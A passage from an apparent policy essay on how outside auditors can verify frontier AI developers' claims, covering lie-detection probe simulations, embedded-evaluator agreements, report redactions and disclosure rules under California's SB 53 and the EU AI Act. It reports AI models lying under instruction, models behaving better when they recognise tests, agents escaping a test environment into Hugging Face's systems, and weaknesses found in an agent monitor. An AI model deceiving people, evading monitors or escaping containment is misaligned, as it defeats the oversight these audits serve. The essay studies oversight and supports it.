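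A probe that saw only the model's predictions stayed at 0.50, regardless of its size or how many queries it had, because an "approve" looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. Averaged over the other settings, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still contains traces of which applicant the model actually processed. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly when the probe could also see inside the model.

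A developer could try to fake the activations too, though Goyal and colleagues expect faking many consistent layers to be harder than changing one answer. Signed records of what the developer's computers ran, a structured transparency tool, would address the swap more directly and reveal less about the model.

### Catching a model in a lie

The third simulation used four language models that anyone can download: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Each had answered questions about whether simple statements were true, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got the same statement right. The probe received the question and the answer but not the instruction.

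Access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, made the largest difference. On average, 100 transcripts with that layer gave an AUROC of 0.92, while 3,000 transcripts without any internals gave 0.90. With that layer and 3,000 transcripts, the probe reached 0.98. Each layer further back added 0.01 or less, and using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

AUROC is not a percentage of correct answers, so the last column below converts it into how many lies an auditor would catch while wrongly flagging 5% of honest answers. The conversion assumes that the suspicion scores for lies and for honest answers both follow bell curves of equal width.

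| What the probe had | AUROC | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internals | 0.90 | 57% |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 | 63% |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 | 90% |
| Maximum data and full access | 0.99 | 95% |
| The same, on unfamiliar kinds of lie | 0.67 | 15% |

Even with the third row's performance, the probe would be hard to use on real traffic. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, a batch of 100,000 answers would contain 100 lies. The probe would catch 90 of them but also flag about 5,000 honest answers.

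The last row is the most important result in the paper. Goyal and colleagues tested whether probes trained on instructed lies could detect other kinds. In one kind, the model denied knowing something after the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, the model changed its answer to a multiple-choice question under similar pressure, and the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts usually made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse. The probes may have partly learned to detect the effects of an instruction to lie, which doesn't help when a model lies without one.

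An auditor of a frontier model would worry most about lies that nobody had anticipated, which is the situation in the last row. If a developer reported only the 0.99, the figure would be accurate but would apply to a different situation.

How well one resource could substitute for another also varied by model. More transcripts could make up for missing layers on Mistral but not, on average, across the four models. With only the text of the answers, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. A law that set a single level of access for every audit of this kind would therefore suit some models badly.

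### What the simulations leave open

The fairness and cheating audits used tiny models with five inputs each, trained on invented data. The language models were real, but they were open models answering benchmark questions. The charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, which makes every combination look better than it would in a typical run. Goyal and colleagues point out that a different auditing method might do better with the same resources.

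The researchers trained the probes on examples they had already labelled as lies or honest answers, or on models whose true fairness gap they knew. A real auditor has few such labels, because it is hired to find out whether a model lies or how large its fairness gap is.

A larger probe did little for lie detection, but auditors may still need a lot of compute. Testing whether a frontier model can carry out a long cyberattack may take thousands of attempts by the model itself, and the simulations included no tests of this kind. They also left out fine-tuning, training data, internal documents and the freedom to choose each question after seeing the last answer.

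The study is still good evidence that one kind of access can replace another in some audits but not all. If a developer refuses to show activations, a fairness auditor can reasonably accept more queries instead, but extra queries wouldn't help an auditor looking for swapped answers.

### Whether documents alone are enough

Documents are often the easiest thing for a developer to hand over. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested how much a developer could hide even when those documents were accurate.

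Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people. A bank that wanted to justify rejecting one applicant could edit the numbers inside its model so that the applicant failed and everyone else's result stayed the same. Chou and colleagues call this hard manipulation. The bank could also train hundreds of ordinary models with slightly different settings and keep one that happened to reject the applicant, which they call soft manipulation.

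Tests on four public datasets about credit, income and reoffending compared editing a model with picking one from many as ways to reverse a decision about a person. Editing the model could reverse the decision for every person examined except one, while keeping its overall error within 1% of the best ordinary model's. At the same tolerance, picking from many models could reverse the decision for only 48.5% of people in a German credit dataset and 4.6% in a US income dataset. Checking the models on several measures of performance instead of one lowered these figures to 35% and 3.4%.

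| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Model picked from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| The above, and queries | Missed | Missed |
| The above, and training data and code | Caught | Missed |
| The above, and a plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

Documents don't reveal an edit to a model or a search for a convenient one, because the developer can truthfully call the first "post-processing" and the second "model selection". Chou and colleagues assume that developers avoid outright lies, which carry penalties. With the code, an auditor can detect an edit by comparing the edited model with the original, but can't detect a search, because the chosen model does result from the code and data the auditor received. To show that the developer chose the model after seeing the results, the auditor needs a plan, fixed in advance, that states which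 models the developer will train and how it will choose between them.

The experiments used tables of data about loans and defendants, and Chou and colleagues say language models may behave differently. They also have no evidence of how often anyone does this. It could happen without bad intent, for instance if a programmer tells an AI coding agent to improve a score and doesn't check how the agent did it.

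A similar problem can arise in safety testing, because developers produce many versions of a model before they release one. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If a developer tests 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The system card could then describe the passing version's test accurately and leave out the other 19.

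To rule this out, the developer could tell an auditor beforehand how many versions it will test, how many times, and which score counts as a pass. Chou and colleagues consider this easy for a single analysis but hard for a product that changes every week. For such products, they suggest keeping dated versions so that an auditor can examine the one that was in use. They reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards in ten areas, including hiring, credit scoring and forensic DNA analysis. Every area required some documentation, but none required registration in advance.

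### Assurance levels

An access level describes what the auditor can see. Readers of an audit also need to know how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. The claims in the table are examples.

| Level | How the auditor works | A claim it could support | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides | "This version passed these tests in May, if the developer described it accurately" | Yes |
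| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | "The developer followed its own safety policy when it released this model" | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems and processes | "The developer controls these risks throughout the company, including in internal use" | No |
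| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, using methods that withstand deception | "The developer is not hiding anything that would change our conclusion" | No |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach AAL-2 soon. The two highest levels need technical and organisational methods that don't exist yet.

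The cheating simulation shows why AAL-1 can't support the claims further down the table. An auditor who sees only answers can't tell whether they came from the right model, so the opinion depends on the developer's honesty. That is tolerable if the auditor discloses this dependence in the report. A customer who read "independently audited" with no level stated would probably assume that the auditor had ruled out deception.

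Brundage and colleagues also expect each level to cost more than the one before it. An auditor's conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks as the developer updates the model, so they want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

### Access like an employee's

Apollo Research (2026), an auditor that studies whether models scheme against their developers, warned in May that outsiders might soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control without deeper access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the finished model shortly before release is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Many also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A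 model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this behaviour because it arose much earlier in development. Goyal and colleagues note that in the only outside investigation, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and couldn't query the main model involved.

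In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and be open about any limits on an auditor's access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Interviews can reveal things that records don't. For example, a log might show that an expert approved every change to the training code, even though she stopped reading the changes months ago. She might admit this in an interview, especially if her manager isn't in the room.

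Anthropic and OpenAI have since interpreted this kind of access differently. Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. OpenAI's November agreements give each auditor the access its evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

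Auditors have an interest in asking for more access, and developers have an interest in giving less. OpenAI's approach is reasonable if the auditor is checking one specific claim. It works badly for a general claim such as "our internal use of AI poses little risk", because nobody can list in advance everything that might prove it wrong.

### Matching access to the claim

These results suggest that an auditor should get just enough access to find out if the claim being audited is false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) supports starting from the claim, since it proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims.

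| Claim | Access that could show it is false | The developer's objection | A narrower arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model treats two groups of applicants alike | Thousands of queries, and the computing power to analyse them | Someone could use that many answers to train a copy | A contract that forbids training on the answers |
| The auditor's answers came from the model on sale | Activations, or signed records of what ran | Activations can help someone reconstruct the weights | Signed records only |
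| The model doesn't deceive its users | Many transcripts, at least one hidden layer, and several kinds of lie | Lie detectors fail on unfamiliar lies, so the access achieves little | The auditor's probe runs on the developer's servers, and only scores leave |
| The model can't help make a pathogen, even after retraining | Fine-tuning, with safeguards off | The test creates a more dangerous model | Work on the developer's premises, and deletion afterwards |
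| The developer didn't pick a version that passed by luck | A plan registered in advance, the code and a log of every test | The log reveals failed experiments and future products | One auditor compares the log with the plan and reports any mismatch |
| Experts review most changes to the training code | Records, a random sample of changes and private interviews | Interviews take up staff time and may touch on legal advice | A fixed number of hours, with legal advice off limits |

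Developers have a strong argument that deeper access increases the risk of leaks. Stolen weights would put the public at risk as well as the company. Even ordinary queries can help outsiders copy a model's abilities or recover some of its training text. Casper and colleagues reply that developers can give deep access without letting the weights leave their servers. Auditors could work on site, as the more than 300 inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear facilities, or prepare their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. But Casper and colleagues admit that nobody has yet designed an interface that is both flexible enough for a rigorous audit and fully secure.

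Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the same fact can be commercially valuable and relevant to safety. A person familiar with such negotiations told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes. For example, a new architecture that let a model do more of its reasoning in activations and less in words could be very valuable to a competitor, but it would also make the chain of thought a less reliable guide to what the model was doing. An auditor relying on the chain of thought would need to know about this change in the model's reasoning, but not how to build the architecture.

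Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk to its secrets than auditors are, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. That is a fair answer to a developer that refuses auditors any access, but it doesn't justify giving every auditor access to everything, because each additional person with access adds to the risk of a leak.

Some evidence now supports the objection that more access sometimes achieves little. In the simulations, access to internals barely helped with fairness, and it made the probes worse on one unfamiliar kind of lie. Developers can reasonably cite the fairness result to keep activations out of a fairness audit. The result on lies instead suggests that the auditor should test on more kinds of lie and claim less certainty.

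Under this rule, an auditor who receives only what is needed to check a stated claim will seldom find a problem that nobody thought to make a claim about. To address this weakness, an audit contract could reserve some time for open-ended work like David Rein's at Anthropic, under the strictest confidentiality terms.

A developer that still refuses the necessary access can narrow its claim. If it won't allow fine-tuning, it can say the model refused dangerous requests in testing, but it shouldn't say the model lacks the knowledge to answer them. When the developer and auditor disagree about whether a request goes too far, Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure in which the developer states its objection and someone else decides.

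## Who decides what auditors may publish

An auditor with enough access to test a claim may still be unable to publish the result. Take the expert who signs off changes to the training code but stopped reading them months ago, and suppose she would admit this to an auditor. The developer has six chances to keep her admission out of the public report, and three of them come before the auditor has met her:

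1. Choice of auditor: the developer decides whom to invite, and it can prefer a firm that rarely asks about working habits.
2. Scope: the contract names the claims, models and dates the auditor may examine. If it covers only test results, code review isn't part of the job.
3. Approved people: the developer may vet the auditor's staff and choose which employees they can talk to. The expert may not be among them.
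4. Confidentiality terms: Reuters has seen a contract that can bar auditors from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The way a company reviews its code is probably confidential.
5. Review: the developer comments on a draft, and "she doesn't read the changes" may turn into "review practices vary".
6. Redaction: the developer removes whatever it still objects to, within the limits of the contract.

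If each of the six independently let through 90% of findings, only 53% would reach the public. Readers would rarely suspect the loss, because a conversation that the developer prevented leaves no visible redaction.

All six controls also have legitimate uses. A company needs to know who is reading its source code, auditors sometimes misread logs, and a published report can reveal trade secrets. So the dispute of autumn 2026 was mostly about the terms of these controls, and less about whether developers should have any.

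### The September pledges and the White House Accord

When METR compared four developers in early 2026, it first gave each company a private report, and each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed that developers let outside auditors work inside their companies. That month he also said these auditors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic and give auditors "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI added that auditors should have "editorial independence".

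Under that phrase, an auditor could be free to draw any conclusion and still need permission to show the evidence. On 22 September OpenAI published principles for outside assessments that lean toward this arrangement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions. OpenAI also expects several auditors to divide the work by expertise, so a single auditor may never see how the parts fit together.

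Late that month President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page statement with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it contains nothing about who chooses the auditor, what the auditor sees or who controls the report. A company could therefore meet it with a much weaker arrangement than the one Altman had promised.

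In a public letter in September, auditors asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI.

### What the developers asked for in private

Reuters reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict control over what embedded auditors could publish, as recently as 5 October. Its sources, two unnamed people who knew about the talks, said the companies feared that auditors' staff would carry secrets to competitors. One said the companies were considering having employees watch the auditors at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

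Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that auditors it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that auditors could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

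These answers mostly fit what the unnamed sources said. A right to approve new firms' reports amounts to a veto, and a right to redact confidential information can cover a great deal, since nearly everything an embedded auditor sees is confidential. One source said Anthropic's talks with some auditors had changed by 8 October, so the reported demands may have been an opening position.

On 15 October Anthropic published more generous terms for METR. It gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and kept only the right to require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question the redactions without revealing the withheld text.

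Reuters describes a system that places Anthropic's auditors at three levels. Auditors at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. The top level, where METR is, adds access close to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

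The arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is less settled. Anthropic announced in September that Faculty would be its first embedded auditor, while the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. The planned work includes evaluating models, attacking them and checking whether they behave as intended. In mid-October Anthropic described all its partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. As a new partner, Faculty would presumably need Anthropic's approval to publish.

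Auditors should arguably have to earn the freedom to publish, because a new firm hasn't shown that it can keep secrets or interpret a developer's data correctly, and a careless biology report could endanger the public. But Anthropic also decides which auditors get more freedom, so a new auditor has a reason to keep its first report mild. Anthropic could reduce this problem by stating the criteria in advance, for example two reports without a leak or a serious factual error.

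### A pilot with silent redactions

METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had already each sent one researcher to try out embedded work at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, accompanied them on site, and supplied devices that never left the premises. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents.

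According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report on the findings, while the public got only a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

Keeping the 61 pages private was reasonable, since they described weaknesses in a monitor. The ban on mentioning redactions is harder to defend, because a sentence such as "OpenAI removed two passages" wouldn't help an attacker. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this, so readers of the summary had to take OpenAI's word for it. They also couldn't tell whether anything had been redacted.

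### The agreements compared

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies models' internals. The table compares the two OpenAI agreements with the most detailed published terms to the summer pilot and METR's two arrangements at Anthropic. METR began the earlier Anthropic arrangement, a review of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, before Amodei's pledge.

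| Agreement | Team and duration | Access | What the developer may remove | May the auditor mention removals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Two people, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Sensitive information | Not independently |
| METR's research-speed review at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October | Data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews | Any non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depended on it |
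| METR embedded at Anthropic | Six people | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Yes, and it may dispute them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Agreed claims, models and periods, and approved employees | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because it is unfavourable | Yes, and how they affect its conclusions |
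| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The right to mention redactions is the clearest improvement on the summer pilot, but the permitted grounds for redaction still differ a lot. A ground as broad as "any non-public information" would cover almost everything an embedded auditor learns. A short list of categories is safer for readers, because the auditor can object when a passage falls outside it. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it can still remove an unfavourable passage that is also confidential.

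Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about such models. If Transluce found that the internal model deceived people far more often than the public ones, its public report would leave this out, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the complete findings. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

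METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its analysis is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire isn't well placed to criticise OpenAI in public if OpenAI might buy it.

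### When the evidence is something an employee said

Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose the expert tells Apollo that she no longer reads the code changes. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this and can publish it if OpenAI does. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo could look for proof in the review records. A log showing that she approved 300 long changes in an hour would be enough without her statement, if the log fell within the agreed scope. Without a confirmation or a log, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something and that this weakened Apollo's conclusions.

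There are sensible reasons for the rule. Employees can be wrong about parts of the company they don't work in, and a casual remark isn't proof. A company may also fear that staff will stop talking freely if their words can appear in a report. Financial auditors have a similar custom of asking managers to confirm their statements in a signed letter.

However, an accountant whose client won't sign may have to withhold an opinion altogether, which is a much stronger penalty than a sentence about limits. The rule also gives OpenAI the most control over facts that only employees can supply. Its lawyers may advise against confirming anything damaging, even if true, because someone could use the confirmation in court. The request could also expose the expert, for example if only three people review training code and Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm that one of them has stopped reading it.

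A better rule would let the auditor publish what several employees separately told it, labeled as their account, alongside the company's reply. Readers could then judge the disagreement.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Most critics of the November agreements objected to their scope and to the approved contacts. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four auditors seemed able to talk to employees at all (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the auditors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

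Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that the company could set different terms for each auditor. It also cited a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

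OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Auditors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most.

The promise of deeper access has some support. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. A six-week trial is also a sensible way to test whether an auditor can work on a company's systems without leaking anything. Despite his criticism, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily.

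The point about standards is weaker. At least one relevant standard exists, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, and Transluce will use it to document its working conditions. Anthropic had also published much broader terms for METR a month earlier. OpenAI may have good reasons for approving each contact in advance, but the lack of an agreed standard doesn't explain why it chose narrower terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. This is probably true, because those commitments are so limited.

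### Correcting errors without a veto

A developer should see a draft of the report, without having the power to approve it, because it knows its own systems best and a false accusation could do real damage. The auditor could give the developer two weeks to point out factual mistakes, decide which corrections to accept, and print any remaining objections at the end of the report. OpenAI publicly disputed the GAO's findings about ChatGPT in much the same way, and readers got both sides.

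It helps if developers comment only on facts and security. After OpenAI gave feedback on their report about the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, though they said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. These edits may well have improved the report. But a change of emphasis can make a serious failure look minor without changing any facts, so auditors should keep a list of the changes they make at the developer's request.

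When auditors delay publishing a weakness so that the company can fix it, the delay needs a deadline, as in software security. A flaw in a monitor might justify 90 days. If nobody at the company reviews code changes, an insider could exploit that too, but the company can start reviewing them right away, so a week or two would be enough.

### A neutral judge of redactions

Transluce has the closest thing to an appeal process. It can take disagreements about access and redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee. Because the committee will receive the unredacted findings, it can compare them with the redacted version to see whether a redaction hides bad news.

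The published terms don't state whether the committee can order OpenAI to restore a passage. Transluce calls the committee independent, and it may well be independent of the executives, but it belongs to OpenAI's foundation. An outside arbiter, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, would be more convincing. The auditor and the developer could choose the arbiter together before the work starts and agree to accept the decision within a week.

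This judge would have to ask whether the passage falls into an agreed category, whether vaguer wording would protect the secret, and whether readers would reach a different conclusion without the passage. If they would, the developer should need a stronger reason to remove it. In the expert's admission, the judge could remove the name of her team and the software it uses, but leave in the fact that nobody was reading the changes.

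The method is harder to apply to METR's review of research speed at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including an estimate, which it considered very uncertain, that AI use accounts for about 80% of the recent speed-up. But readers can't examine much of the evidence for that estimate.

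Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. This is a serious argument, because a competitor could copy a method within weeks, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. A neutral judge could separate the two reasons by asking whether a competitor could act on each redacted passage, and might well have agreed with Anthropic about many of them.

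Involving a judge would mean one more person knows the secrets, but the judge would see only the disputed passages, which is far less than the auditor has already seen.

### Saying that something is missing

The simplest remedy is for auditors to note when a developer has redacted a report. Suppose developers remove something important from one report in five. If auditors can't mention it, readers have to assume that every report has a one-in-five chance of a serious gap. If auditors always mention it, readers can trust the other four reports more and treat only the fifth with caution, which also benefits honest developers.

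In its November report, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's admission that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Readers learned how much they were relying on METR, but they still couldn't check its reasoning.

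The redactions didn't prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review too, so the disagreement is some evidence that Anthropic didn't use redactions to suppress unwelcome conclusions.

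A useful redaction note would state what kind of material was removed, whether a conclusion depends on it, whether the auditor agrees with the redaction, and who holds the full text. An auditor could do this without revealing any secrets by writing, "We removed one paragraph about training methods at the developer's request. It supports our second conclusion, we think a shorter cut would have been enough, and the board committee has the original."

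Auditors may choose to leave things out of a report, and no note can record those omissions. METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting auditors after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their Hugging Face report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that auditors know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs OpenAI's permission to return in 2027. If the law required developers to admit an auditor, they couldn't respond to a harsh report by inviting nobody the next time, but they could still pick a milder auditor unless someone else made the choice.

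## What regulators receive and what they may pass on

The law sets out what a developer must send to regulators and when, whereas auditors can work inside a developer only for as long as it allows them to. But most of what regulators receive is the developer's own reporting about itself, and the same laws limit whom officials may share it with.

### California's public reports and private summaries

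*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, is California's main law on frontier models and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework describes how the company handles ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside assessments, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

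The company must also follow its own framework, or California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise little. If a framework says "we will test for biological risk before release", almost any test will satisfy it. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and co-authors lists two choices California still has to make as it implements the law: how detailed frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will make yearly recommendations on coverage, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. Coverage currently depends on computing power, which outsiders can only estimate.

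When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example if a model gave expert help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. This exclusion is sensible for a textbook fact, but a developer could also claim it for a model that collects scattered facts and arranges them into a usable procedure.

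A model that only the company's own staff use doesn't need a transparency report. Instead, a large developer sends the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to OES. The law doesn't specify what the summary must contain. The questions about internal use that Charnock and colleagues proposed would be a good start.

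OES must restrict these summaries to people with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 it will publish anonymised totals of safety incidents, but the law doesn't require a similar count of internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many companies filed one. OES could publish company names and filing dates without revealing anything useful to an attacker or a competitor.

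Developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers of the METR and Redwood summary on OpenAI had no such assurance. But developers decide what to redact and don't have to send the original to the state. An official who suspected a developer of redacting material as a trade secret only because it was embarrassing might need a lawsuit to find out.

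An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone isn't enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that other critics consider even these duties too heavy. This objection is more convincing for a smaller company that has just crossed the computing threshold than for one that already publishes a system card and has little extra to write. But the smaller company has to disclose only the basic facts if its revenue is below $500 million.

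### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more documents and much stronger powers. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how a developer can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

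The code includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers topics such as the model's design, training process, data and energy use. Each entry is marked for the AI Office, for national authorities or for downstream providers, which are companies that build the model into their own products. A company making hospital software needs to know what inputs the model accepts and which uses its developer forbids, but not how much computing power the training took, so the entry on computing power goes only to the authorities. The form applies the idea behind contextual integrity by pairing each type of information with a recipient.

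The transmission principles differ too. Downstream providers get their part without having to ask, and if they request further information they need, the developer should normally answer within 14 days. Authorities get their part only on request, and must state the legal basis and purpose. The code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information but doesn't require them to.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Under the code, it then prepares a Safety and Security Model Report, in which it explains what risks it found, how it tested for them and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs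 from each relevant evaluation, so officials see some raw evidence that the developer didn't pick.

The AI Office receives this report by the time the model goes on sale in the EU, with no redactions except those required by national security law. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one on time. The developer has to update the report if new evidence seriously undermines its reasons for calling the risk acceptable.

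The public is entitled to much less. Developers publish a summary of the Model Report only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken safeguards. California requires developers to publish a report without that condition. European readers may therefore learn more about a model from the report its developer publishes for California.

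Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with turnover of $20 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

### New York, Illinois and the number of recipients

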